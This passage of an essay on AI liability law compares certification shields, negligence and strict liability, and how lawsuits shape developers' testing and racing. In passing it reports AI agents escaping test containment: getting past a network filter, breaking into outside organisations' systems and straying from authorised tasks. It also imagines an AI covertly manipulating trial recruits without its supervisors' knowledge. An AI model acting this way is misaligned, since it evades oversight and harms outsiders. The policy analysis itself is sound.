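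The value of a certificate depends on what the developer would owe without one. Suppose the flaw in the worked example could do harm only through misuse, and that certification required the $50 million test. Under strict liability, a certificate would save the developer the $100 million it expected to pay for flaws that the test missed. Under negligence, a developer that ran the test would owe nothing if courts made no mistakes, so the certificate would mainly protect it from a jury's errors. A state that first made developers strictly liable might therefore persuade more of them to seek certificates, but certified developers would then owe nothing to the victims of flaws that the test missed.

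Ball also suggests weaker forms of protection. The certificate could cover only harm below a certain size, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that, courts could presume that the developer took reasonable care unless victims prove otherwise, or the developer could have no protection. A state could also apply that presumption to all claims instead of blocking any of them.

### Whether a shield rewards paperwork

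California considered a similar scheme in SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney. As introduced, the bill would have made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage unless the defendant had committed intentional misconduct. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifiers.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April 2025 hearing, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, warned that the bill would encourage a "check-the-box" approach to safety. Once a developer had its certificate, it would have little financial reason to look for new dangers or do more than the certifier required. Certifiers would compete for customers and might lower their standards to attract them.

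The bill would have protected deployers too. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that noticed serious safety problems in certified driving software but still put its vehicles on the road. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. A deployer might also have avoided examining the software so that nobody could accuse it of intentional harm.

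The harm a shield does depends on what the certifier requires. If the certifier in the worked example required only $1 million of paperwork, a developer interested only in its own costs would skip the test and save $53 million, and society would face $500 million of expected harm instead of $100 million. If the certifier required the test, the developer would run it, as it would under a negligence rule that courts applied well.

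In response to the worry about lax certifiers, Ball says the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence. Every developer that relied on that certifier would then lose its protection, so a careful company would have a reason to avoid one with a reputation for leniency. This could help, but a developer might doubt that the commission would punish several large companies for one certifier's failure. Revocation could also come too late for the victims. Under the original SB 813, a certificate valid at the time of an injury would have remained a defence even if the state later revoked the certifier's licence.

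Supporters of the California bill argued that independent experts could update standards faster than a government agency. The certifier would also set its standards before anyone was hurt, whereas a jury decides afterwards. The exception for gross negligence in Ball's version partly answers the paperwork objection, since a developer that ran no serious tests could still face a lawsuit. But a developer would have little reason to run a useful test that its certifier did not require, such as the additional $20 million test that strict liability would encourage.

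A presumption of reasonable care is a better compromise than complete protection because a victim could still show that a certified developer had ignored an obvious danger. In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace complete protection with this presumption in California's SB 813. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the May version, which included the presumption.

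The final law, signed by Governor Newsom on 9 September 2026 and reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not include that presumption. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Courts already treat compliance with safety standards in much the same way. The clause does not require a good result, so a victim might also use an unfavourable audit against the developer.

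The law requires a state agency to set up, by 1 January 2028, a system for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organisations, but it does not require any developer to undergo an audit. The auditors may accept payment from the companies they assess, but the amount cannot depend on the result. They must stay independent of those companies and report on their methods every year. A second law signed the same day, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

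Without a shield, a developer's main reasons to commission an audit are to reassure customers and to have evidence in court that it took care. The software industry group BSA objected that the state might favour particular evaluation methods too early, and that people might come to expect a state-designated auditor even where another form of accountability would work better. If people did come to expect one, a jury might regard a developer without an audit as careless, which would put some pressure on developers to take part in the voluntary system.

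### Illinois and protection for the largest disasters

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would have offered AI firms protection from liability without requiring an independent certifier. Quartz (2026), citing Wired, reported that OpenAI supported the bill. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) described this as a change for the company, which had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. The bill did not get out of committee. The Illinois General Assembly's record of the bill, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May.

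SB 3444 would have protected a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm must kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. It must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI system that, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

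To qualify for the bill's protection, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report summarising its test results. The protocol would have to describe the developer's tests, danger thresholds and any use of outside evaluators. But the bill sets no minimum amount of testing and does not require a model to pass. A developer could write a weak protocol, follow it exactly and still qualify, as long as its conduct was not reckless. It could skip both documents if it did not foresee a material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

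The paperwork objection is therefore much stronger against SB 3444 than against Ball's scheme. One defence of the bill is that publication lets outsiders criticise a weak protocol, although the developer could redact trade secrets and information that might compromise security. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. That would provide a real outside check, but the developer could choose a cheaper option instead.

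SB 3444 would also shield a developer that had followed its own protocol from liability for catastrophes, but not for smaller accidents. If an AI agent acting by itself killed 99 people and caused no other serious injuries, their families could sue the developer for negligence, but if it killed 100, the bill could block all their claims. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act would do the reverse, imposing strict liability once a developer's models had killed 100 people. Ball's weaker version would likewise reduce or remove a developer's protection as the harm grew.

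## Whether the threat of lawsuits makes developers look for dangers or avoid finding them

Testing a model shows the developer dangers it can still prevent, but also creates a record that a victim's lawyers may later obtain. Suppose the developer's testers had once got the model to write attack code like the program used against the hospital. The hospital could use the testers' notes, which would not exist without the test, to argue that the model was able to write that program and that the company knew it.

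Both sides accept that the threat of lawsuits can lead developers to look for dangers or to avoid finding them. They disagree about which effect is larger and whether strict liability would shift the balance. The answer may also vary by decision. A company that tests thoroughly might still prefer not to follow up or publish an ambiguous result.

### What a developer gains by learning about a risk

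*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) studies whether liability gives people enough reason to find out how dangerous their activity is. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises and extends that analysis. In the 2014 paper's version, an accident does a lot of damage if the activity is dangerous and little if it is safe. Someone who knows which kind of activity it is can choose a suitable level of care, but someone who doesn't know has to choose a single level, which will be too low if the activity is dangerous and too high if it is safe.

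Let *C(D)* be the lowest achievable cost of care and accidents together when the person knows the activity is dangerous, *C(S)* the same when they know it is safe, and *C(U)* the lowest expected cost when they don't know. If the chance of danger is *q*, the information is worth:

*V* = *C(U)* − [*q·C(D)* + (1 − *q*)*·C(S)*]

The value of information about a risk is never negative, because an informed person could always ignore it and take the same care as before. Under strict liability the injurer bears the costs of both care and harm, so it gains as much from learning about the risk as society does. Ignorance is no defence, since the court doesn't consider what the injurer knew. Shavell concluded that strict liability leads to the right amount of investigation as well as the right amount of care.

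Part of the gain from testing comes from avoiding unnecessary precautions. Suppose a developer could prevent the $10 billion harm in the worked example with a filter that costs $100 million in lost sales. Without a test, a strictly liable developer would install the filter on every model, because $100 million is less than the $500 million of expected harm. With a perfect test, it would install the filter only on the one model in 20 that has the flaw, at an average cost of $5 million per model. The test would be worth an average of $95 million per model even though it prevented no additional harm.

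Shavell found that under negligence, the incentive to investigate depends on the details of the rule. In the original worked example, the test and the average repair together cost $54 million. If courts consider it careless to skip the test, the developer runs it. If courts ask only whether the developer fixed the flaws it knew about, a developer that never tested owes nothing and saves the $54 million. Courts might instead judge with hindsight and consider it careless to release a model with any repairable flaw, known or not. Ignorance would then not protect the developer from liability, just as it does not under strict liability.

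Negligence can also lead to too much investigation, according to a result by Kaplow and Shavell that Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe. Suppose a test always finds the flaw, the repair prevents only 80 per cent of the harm, and the court judges with hindsight. A developer that doesn't test expects to pay $500 million in damages. One that tests and repairs pays no damages, although $100 million of expected harm remains. After the average repair cost of $5 million, the test is worth $495 million to the developer but only $395 million to society, so the developer might buy a test that costs more than it is worth to society.

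These results assume that companies care only about average costs and have no insurance. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can make ignorance attractive under either rule. A company that knows no more than its insurer can buy cover at a price based on the average risk. Once it has tested, the price may depend on what it found. Testing could therefore raise or lower its premiums, and a company that dislikes that uncertainty may prefer not to test. This probably matters less to a large developer than to a small one, and an insurer could prevent it by refusing to quote a price until the company had tested. Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance would work better with such a condition.

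### How a test result can hurt a company

In Shavell's analysis, a strictly liable company pays the same damages whatever it knew. But American juries may award punitive damages if the company was recklessly indifferent to other people's safety, and evidence that it knew of a danger helps to prove this. They may also award more for pain and suffering if they think the company behaved badly. Ramakrishnan points out that both remain possible under strict liability, so he thinks switching to it would at most partly remove the incentive to avoid finding dangers. Bad test results can also frighten customers and attract regulators even if nobody sues.

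In the worked example, the test gains a strictly liable developer $346 million, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a flaw the test missed later causes harm. The developer would skip the test only if it expected the test records to add more than $34.6 billion to the damages each time this happened, about three and a half times the harm itself. Extra damages that large seem unlikely for a company that repaired every flaw it found.

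If the developer was going to release the model anyway, the additional $20 million test, which finds half of the remaining flaws, would gain it about $32 million. Extra damages of about $6.1 billion per incident, or 60 per cent of the harm, would wipe out this gain. Fear of creating evidence is therefore more likely to stop a company from investigating a faint warning sign than from running its basic tests.

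Testing is most dangerous to a company when it would not act on the result. If a company is determined to release its model before a rival does, it gains nothing from learning about a flaw it has no time to fix, and the test could only provide evidence for a claim of recklessness. Such a company has a selfish reason not to test, even under strict liability.

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability could make matters worse. A victim who can prove causation no longer has to prove carelessness, so evidence of causation exposes the company to larger payouts. He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights openly or keep the model on its own servers, where it can log what users do. Suppose the model would do $100 million of expected harm on the company's servers, and victims could trace 80 per cent of it through the logs. With open weights it would do $200 million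 of expected harm, but victims could trace only 20 per cent. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $80 million if it kept the model on its servers and $40 million if it chose the more dangerous open release. Under negligence, a court might find the open release careless and the use of company servers reasonable, so the developer would expect to pay $40 million for the open release and nothing for the safer option.

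This is a good argument against strict liability without a way to trace harm, but it is mainly about logs, because a laboratory test showing that a model can write attack code does not prove that the model wrote the program a criminal used. The example also relies on courts being willing to judge the release decision, which Weil doubts.

Negligence law also gives developers a reason not to test. Weil objects that if nobody ran a test, a victim will struggle to prove that it would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the burden of proof in such situations. When a company fails to warn about a danger, for instance, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court allowed an inference of causation where a careless act had made a particular kind of accident more likely and that kind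 of accident then happened.

A court that applied this reasoning to AI could let a jury infer that the missing test would have mattered, which would remove much of the advantage of not testing. But judges relax the rule most readily when the evidence of carelessness is strong, and a company that investigated little may have left little evidence of what it should have known.

AI companies have fewer outside reasons to look for dangers than many other manufacturers. Ramakrishnan notes, for example, that federal agencies can require tests of chemicals and recalls of dangerous cars. He doesn't think AI developers act only from narrow self-interest, but he sees no good reason to assume that they are much more altruistic than other companies. He concludes that relying on lawsuits alone could discourage developers from doing the investigations that society most needs from them.

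### How lawsuits bring test records to light

A lawsuit can also reveal what a company would rather keep private. In a negligence case, the victim's lawyers have to show what the company did wrong, so they have reason to demand test reports, internal messages and release plans. Ramakrishnan cites empirical studies suggesting that damage to a company's reputation can deter it more than the money it loses. He also cites research finding that investigations by private plaintiffs have helped bring about car recalls.

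Strict liability, like a malfunction rule, would give lawyers less need to search a developer's records for evidence of carelessness, so in this respect negligence does more to inform the public. But the prospect of disclosure might also make a cautious executive tell staff not to write down their worries. Lawsuits can only bring out records that exist, and many cases settle before the public sees those records.

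### Remedies for wilful ignorance

Requiring companies to keep records is the simplest remedy. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would let a court draw an inference against a developer that could not produce its test results. This would discourage developers from destroying bad results or failing to record them. It would do less to discourage them from skipping tests, unless the law also listed which test results they must have.

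*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that documentation is in companies' own interest because it can reduce their liability. It cites research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of a company's governance can have this effect. This argument and Ramakrishnan's can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because a record helps a company that dealt with a danger it found but hurts one that found the same danger and carried on.

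An organisation can also complete its paperwork while remaining wilfully ignorant of dangers. Before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, according to research that Kierans and colleagues cite, Japan's system of nuclear governance encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance. Kierans and colleagues want AI developers to document how they weighed risks against other aims, and want outsiders to validate the results. Such documents would show whether a company had acted on a warning, so its lawyers might resist writing them.

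A legislature could instead limit the use of test results in court. Federal courts already have a similar rule for repairs. A victim generally cannot use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the company was careless, because allowing this might discourage companies from making improvements. California has a comparable rule, but its courts do not apply it to strict product liability claims.

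Extending this protection to all pre-release tests would go too far, because victims couldn't use the best evidence against a company that found a serious danger and released the model anyway, and that company deserves protection least. A narrower rule could protect a test result only if the developer promptly reported it to a regulator and fixed the problem before release. Victims could still use results that the developer ignored, so a developer would gain most by testing and then acting on the results. The rule would be harder to apply to partial fixes, which are common with jailbreaks.

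Independent testers would address the problem more directly, because the company could no longer decide to leave a risk untested. Ramakrishnan wants government institutions or credibly neutral outside experts to have the power to make sure that developers investigate risks properly. A developer that hires its own testers can give them little time or a narrow assignment. The UK's AI Security Institute ran short of time when testing GPT-6 Astra, even though it is a government body. A law could guarantee testers a minimum period with the model and let them publish their results without the developer's permission.

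### What the chatbot lawsuits show so far

Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI cut its safety evaluation to a week. According to Ramakrishnan, it also alleges that the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for experts to attack the model. Several other families have repeated the claim about shortened testing. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, also alleges that Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o knowing that safety testing had been cut short. OpenAI's defence that the model passed thorough testing relies partly on a safety scorecard it publishes.

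If the allegation is true, the existing threat of lawsuits did not prevent a rushed evaluation. The Raines allege that OpenAI rushed because it wanted to launch a day before Google, which is an ordinary competitive motive. Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI shortened the tests to avoid creating evidence that could be used in a lawsuit.

The case still illustrates both incentives. Objections from OpenAI's safety staff have become part of the case against the company, which might lead a nervous lawyer to discourage written warnings. The scorecard has become part of the company's defence, which gives developers a reason to run tests and publish the results, but also to choose tests that the model is likely to pass.

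The number of cases has grown quickly. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated lawsuits by 1 December. Late in the year, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) reported that the families were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible.

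Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that a federal judge let one related case continue in April. The estate of Adams's son had sued in federal court, while her estate had sued in state court. The judge decided only that the two cases were different enough to run at the same time, and did not decide whether OpenAI had tested its model carefully.

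In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in 2024 over her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025, and in January 2026 the company and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle. As a result, no jury will decide whether Character.AI tested its chatbots properly, and the public may never see much of the evidence that a trial would have brought out.

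### Repairs after harm and changes before release

Both companies changed their products after Garcia and the Raines sued. Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers, and in November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines filed their suit. Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, but does not attribute the retirement to the lawsuits.

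These changes may well prevent further harm, but companies made them to products that people were already using. Strict liability is also supposed to lead companies to find such problems before release. Evidence of that would be a change in what a company tests or in which results make it delay a launch.

OpenAI has made at least two changes of this kind. In April 2025 it rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o overly flattering and agreeable. Soon afterwards it admitted that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but it had released the update because its other tests and a trial with users looked good. It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future launches. This was months before the Raines sued, so their lawsuit cannot explain it. In making the admission, OpenAI also published test evidence that plaintiffs could use against it.

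The other change came in October 2025, two months after the Raines' suit. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance on the chatbot, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. The timing makes this the best evidence from these cases that lawsuits can widen testing. But in September the Federal Trade Commission had ordered OpenAI, Character.AI and other companies to explain how they evaluated the effects of companion chatbots on children, and the press had covered the deaths widely, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the lawsuits. The suits also relied on existing law, including negligence, so they can't show what a general rule of strict liability would have added.

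Some plaintiffs ask for changes as well as money. Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt after long conversations with GPT-4o, wants a court to make OpenAI end conversations about self-harm automatically, according to Reuters. He also wants OpenAI to stop marketing its platforms without proper safety disclosures. An order like this could require a specific safeguard even if the company thought damages would be cheaper. The court would then have to choose the precaution, a choice that strict liability is meant to leave to developers.

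### Restraint without a strict liability statute

In 2026 developers held back some powerful models although no American statute made them strictly liable for harm the models might do. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to find and fix flaws in important software. Ramakrishnan notes Anthropic's claim that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic restricted access to the later Claude Mythos 5 in a similar way.

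OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face break-in and again in September, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The September pause covered other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests, and in August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

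The Mythos restriction and the shelved OpenAI release are more useful evidence than the pauses, because in both cases the company limited or withheld a model before the public could use it. The pauses mostly followed accidents and are closer to repairs, although they may also have prevented harm from later models.

Even without a strict liability statute, the companies had reason to worry about lawsuits. Anthropic could expect a negligence suit if it gave everyone a tool that its own tests had shown to be good at breaking into software, and someone used it to attack a hospital. Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI for negligence. Existing liability may therefore have contributed to this restraint, as may fear of new legislation.

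There are commercial explanations too. Businesses are unlikely to trust a supplier whose agents attack other companies, so a pause may have been worth more to OpenAI than the time it lost. A developer can still earn money from a restricted model by selling access to large customers, and announcing that a model is too dangerous for general release is a memorable way to advertise its abilities. The people who run these companies may also have wanted to avoid a disaster. It is impossible to tell from public statements how much each of these reasons mattered.

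Companies evidently don't need strict liability to make them hold back a model whose dangers are dramatic and easy to demonstrate. These cases are weaker evidence about ordinary residual risk, such as the 1 per cent chance of a flaw that remains after a model passes its tests. Customers and journalists can't see that risk, so a company that ignores it will usually keep its good reputation. Shavell's argument for strict liability adds most for risks of this kind.

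The threat of lawsuits has not stopped the leading developers from publishing embarrassing results. OpenAI published GPT-5.6 Sol's attacks on decoys, and Anthropic published its doubts about biological weapons, although both could have expected a hostile lawyer to read them. But the threat might still have stopped some tests from being run, and outsiders can't tell from voluntary publications how often that happens.

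### Liability for accidents during tests

The break-ins at Hugging Face and the three other organisations happened during tests that were supposed to be contained. Making developers pay for such accidents would give them a reason to isolate their models better, but it would also make dangerous tests more expensive. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether developers also have to pay for harm their models cause after release.

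Suppose the $50 million test in the worked example has a 2 per cent chance of letting the model escape and do $1 billion of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is $20 million. Better isolation would cost $5 million and reduce the chance to 0.2 per cent, leaving $2 million of expected harm. A developer that owes nothing for accidents during tests has no financial reason to buy the isolation. A strictly liable developer would buy it, because doing so would cut its expected costs from $20 million to $7 million, including the price of the isolation. If the developer is also strictly liable for harm after release, it still gains $339 million from the test, so it runs the test with the better isolation.

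Strict liability can instead discourage testing if it covers only the test. Suppose the developer expects to owe nothing for harm after release, and runs the test only because a reputation for safety is worth $60 million to it. The test and average repairs cost $54 million. Under strict liability, isolation and the remaining accident risk would raise this to $61 million, so the developer would drop the test and society would lose $339 million. Under negligence, the developer would pay for isolation but not for the remaining accidents, so its costs would be $59 million and it would still run the test.

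A negligence rule may work better for containment than for release decisions. A court can ask whether the company disconnected the model from the internet, limited its permissions and monitored it, and can compare its precautions with those of other companies. The developer also has logs of its tests, so the victim may find it easier to prove what happened than the hospital would. Strict liability would still have the advantage of making the developer pay for isolation flaws that no court would have recognised in advance.

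Better isolation can make a test less informative, because testers cannot see what a model would do on a real network if it cannot reach one. Developers can reduce this problem by building realistic copies of networks and planting decoys, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in, but that takes money and time. Liability would make the extra work worthwhile for the most dangerous tests and might end some tests with little value. It might also end tests whose results would mainly help other developers or the public, because the company would bear the risk and receive only part of the benefit. A government that wanted those tests could pay for them or provide secure facilities.

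A statute would also need to keep the developer liable for tests it hires others to run. If only the tester were liable, a developer could pass its most dangerous experiments to a small contractor and avoid the cost of containing them.

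## Harm larger than a developer can pay for, and the race to release first

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. The damages beyond what it can pay do not influence its decisions, because a court cannot collect them. In the worked example, the flaw causes $10 billion of harm, which is more than many companies could pay.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard economic treatment. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, *h* the harm and *A* the firm's assets. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p(x)h*. If *A* is less than *h*, a strictly liable firm minimises *x* + *p(x)A* instead. Preventing an accident is then worth less to the firm than to society, so the firm takes too little care and does too much of the dangerous activity.

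Suppose the developer in the worked example has assets of $1 billion. Without the test, it has a 5 per cent chance of losing them, an expected loss of $50 million. The test and repair cut this to $10 million but cost $54 million, so the developer is $14 million worse off if it tests. Testing saves the developer money only if its assets exceed $1.35 billion, but society gains $346 million from the test whatever the developer's assets.

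A developer must have far more to lose before strict liability deters release than before it encourages testing. If the model passes and release is worth $80 million, a strictly liable developer would hold the model back only if it had more than about $7.7 billion to lose. A company with $3 billion would run the test but release the model anyway. As developers' assets shrink, strict liability therefore loses its main advantage over negligence well before it stops encouraging tests.

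### Whether negligence works better near insolvency

Shavell found that a negligence rule can deter a firm that strict liability does not, because a firm that takes due care owes nothing under negligence. In the example, a developer under a negligence rule has a 5 per cent chance of losing its assets if it skips the test and no chance if it runs the test. Testing is worth its cost to the developer once its assets exceed $1.08 billion, compared with $1.35 billion under strict liability. But if the court does not hold the developer liable for harm from flaws that the test would have missed, the threshold under negligence is also $1.35 billion.

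Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion of property damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence the safer choice might persuade a jury that the developer was careful, and a company with so much at stake would greatly value even a modestly better chance of survival.

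If the developer has $500 billion and the riskier release earns an extra $1 billion, the safer one is more profitable only if it lowers the chance that a court finds the developer careless by more than 20 percentage points. After a trillion-dollar disaster, a jury might well not draw so fine a distinction between the two releases. Even the safer release carried $10 billion of expected harm, and the victims' lawyers would argue that no careful company would have gone ahead with it.

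In Ramakrishnan's more detailed example, a developer with $5 billion chooses among three safety programmes to prevent a $200 billion catastrophe. With no programme, the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to a strictly liable developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,010m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m |
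| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the other two, depending on how well courts track the reductions in risk. He is right about the advanced programme, because a developer that expected a court to accept that programme as reasonable would pay $50 million for it and owe no damages.

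A court that weighed costs and benefits accurately would require the comprehensive programme, because it saves society $650 million more than the advanced one. But the developer would rather adopt the basic programme and be found careless if disaster struck, at a total expected cost of $60 million, than spend $200 million on the comprehensive one. In this example, then, a lenient court would get more safety out of the developer than an accurate one. Whichever rule a court applies, the threat of losing $5 billion cannot justify spending more than the company expects to lose.

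Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence gives a company's lawyers more influence, because the general counsel can tell the chief executive that matching or exceeding the best testing practice offers some protection against ruin. He thinks lawyers would have no such argument under strict liability, leaving decisions to people who may be less sensitive to risk. This overstates the contrast, since a test that makes a disaster less likely also protects a strictly liable company. But strict liability does not reward work that makes a disaster smaller, such as a faster way of shutting a model down, if the disaster would bankrupt the company anyway.

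### What the largest developers could pay

The leading companies are much larger than the firm with $1 billion. On 29 September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. A $10 billion award would hurt OpenAI but probably not bankrupt it, so the earlier calculations about testing still apply to it.

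*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. No AI company could pay for a pandemic. OpenAI might not be able to pay for another Katrina either, despite its valuation. A valuation mostly reflects the profits that investors expect, and they would expect much less from a company that had just caused a catastrophe. Google and Meta also have large advertising businesses to draw on.

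For the biggest developers, then, the judgment-proof problem arises mainly in catastrophes, but a start-up or small laboratory that publishes a capable open-weight model could face it after an accident like the one in the worked example.

### What a rival does to the cost of testing

Suppose the test takes two months, and the $1 billion model will be worth only $400 million if a rival releases a similar one first. If the chance of this is 60 per cent, the delay costs the developer $360 million on average. That is more than the $346 million the developer would otherwise gain from testing under strict liability, so it skips the test. Most of the developer's loss from waiting would be the rival's gain, and the rival's customers would get a similar model. The loss to society is therefore much smaller, and the test is probably still worth running.

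Liability on every developer can change this calculation by slowing the rival too. Suppose the chance of being overtaken is 90 per cent if the rival releases without testing and 30 per cent if it tests. The expected loss from waiting is then $540 million in the first case and $180 million in the second. Each company will test if it expects the other to, and will otherwise skip the test. Strict liability makes it possible that both will test but does not guarantee it, because two companies that distrust each other could both keep skipping the test. A law requiring both to test would remove that risk. Neither measure would do much about a foreign rival it did not cover.

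Elon Musk, the head of xAI, has described reasoning of this kind. In remarks that Friedman quotes, he said he dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realised they were being developed whether or not he took part.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that without liability, a shared danger may not deter companies from releasing a system. Suppose a developer believes that its rival is about to release an equally dangerous system, and that either release has a 10 per cent chance of ruining both companies. If the developer releases first, it has a 90 per cent chance of winning a prize worth, say, $100 billion. If it waits, it wins nothing and faces the same chance of ruin. Because the risk of ruin is the same either way, it does not affect the developer's choice, however severe the ruin would be.

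Liability does not cancel out, because only the company that releases the system has to pay. In this simplified version, the developer would wait if it faced damages of more than $900 billion. In Tan's two-player model, liability removes the incentive for harmful early release once it reaches the total loss to both players, which is twice what each suffers. No company could pay that much after a catastrophe, and after the worst kind there might be no court to order payment. Tan replies that liability deters in advance, because the same flaw could cause a survivable failure or an unsurvivable one, and a developer cannot tell beforehand which it would be. That is a fair point about flaws that could also do moderate damage, but the deterrent still comes only from disasters that leave the company able to pay.

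*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also models two firms and a disaster that would end both firms' profits, but reaches a more hopeful result. Evenly matched firms both pause when their systems are only slightly more capable than safety research can handle, but race when the gap is larger. Greater danger favours pausing, whereas in Tan's analysis it only widens the range of cases in which companies release a system they shouldn't. The difference comes largely from what each company expects of the other, since Tan assumes that the rival is already racing.

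How much liability could slow AI companies down depends on why they hurry. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons: each laboratory wants to win the commercial contest, and each bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. In the main scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4 per cent. The contest accounts for 65 per cent of that difference in risk, or 44 per cent in a scenario where racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe.

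A rule that only made each laboratory bear the risk it creates for the others would leave the contest in place. Gan makes a related criticism of the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. These percentages come from a simulation, not from measurements. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the simulated laboratories would race at the speed the scenario assumed, and left out harm to the public. Strict liability would make companies liable for that harm too, so it could slow a race by more than these percentages, as long as the companies could pay.

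*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) is the study closest to the question of testing. It models a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and finding out what harm the product does. When several firms compete for the whole market, each spends less on looking for harm than a monopolist would, because that spending weakens its competitive position. Their total spending on the search may still be higher than the monopolist's. To take invented figures, if a monopolist had a 40 per cent chance of discovering a danger and each of three rivals had a 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one rival found it would be about 49 per cent. The extra searching helps most when the danger is common to all the firms' products and the discovery is public. It does little to uncover a flaw peculiar to one company's model. Figueroa and colleagues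 also find that the total is more likely to rise when luck largely decides the winner, because looking for harm then does less to reduce a firm's chance of winning.

There is little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that falling behind in a race leads players to make unsafe choices. The finding came from exploratory analysis, and unsafe choices in the experiment endangered only the player who made them. If companies behave the same way, developers that have fallen behind are the most tempted to skip tests, and they may also have the least money to lose in a lawsuit.

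### Extra damages in smaller accidents

If nobody could pay for the largest disasters, a court could charge a company for risking one when it causes a smaller harm, as Weil proposes for what he calls uninsurable risks. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a drug with dangerous side effects. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates them into joining without telling its supervisors. If such a system caused harm that money can compensate, but could easily have caused a catastrophe, the company would pay punitive damages for that risk.

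Suppose a model has a 0.01 per cent chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. Suppose also that the same weakness has a 1 per cent chance of causing a smaller accident that the company would survive. To make the company's expected payments for smaller accidents equal $1 billion, a court would have to award $100 billion each time one happened. The company might not be able to pay that much. A developer with $20 billion would face an expected charge of at most $200 million, a fifth of the expected harm. The method works better if smaller accidents are more common. With a 10 per cent chance of one, the award would fall to $10 billion.

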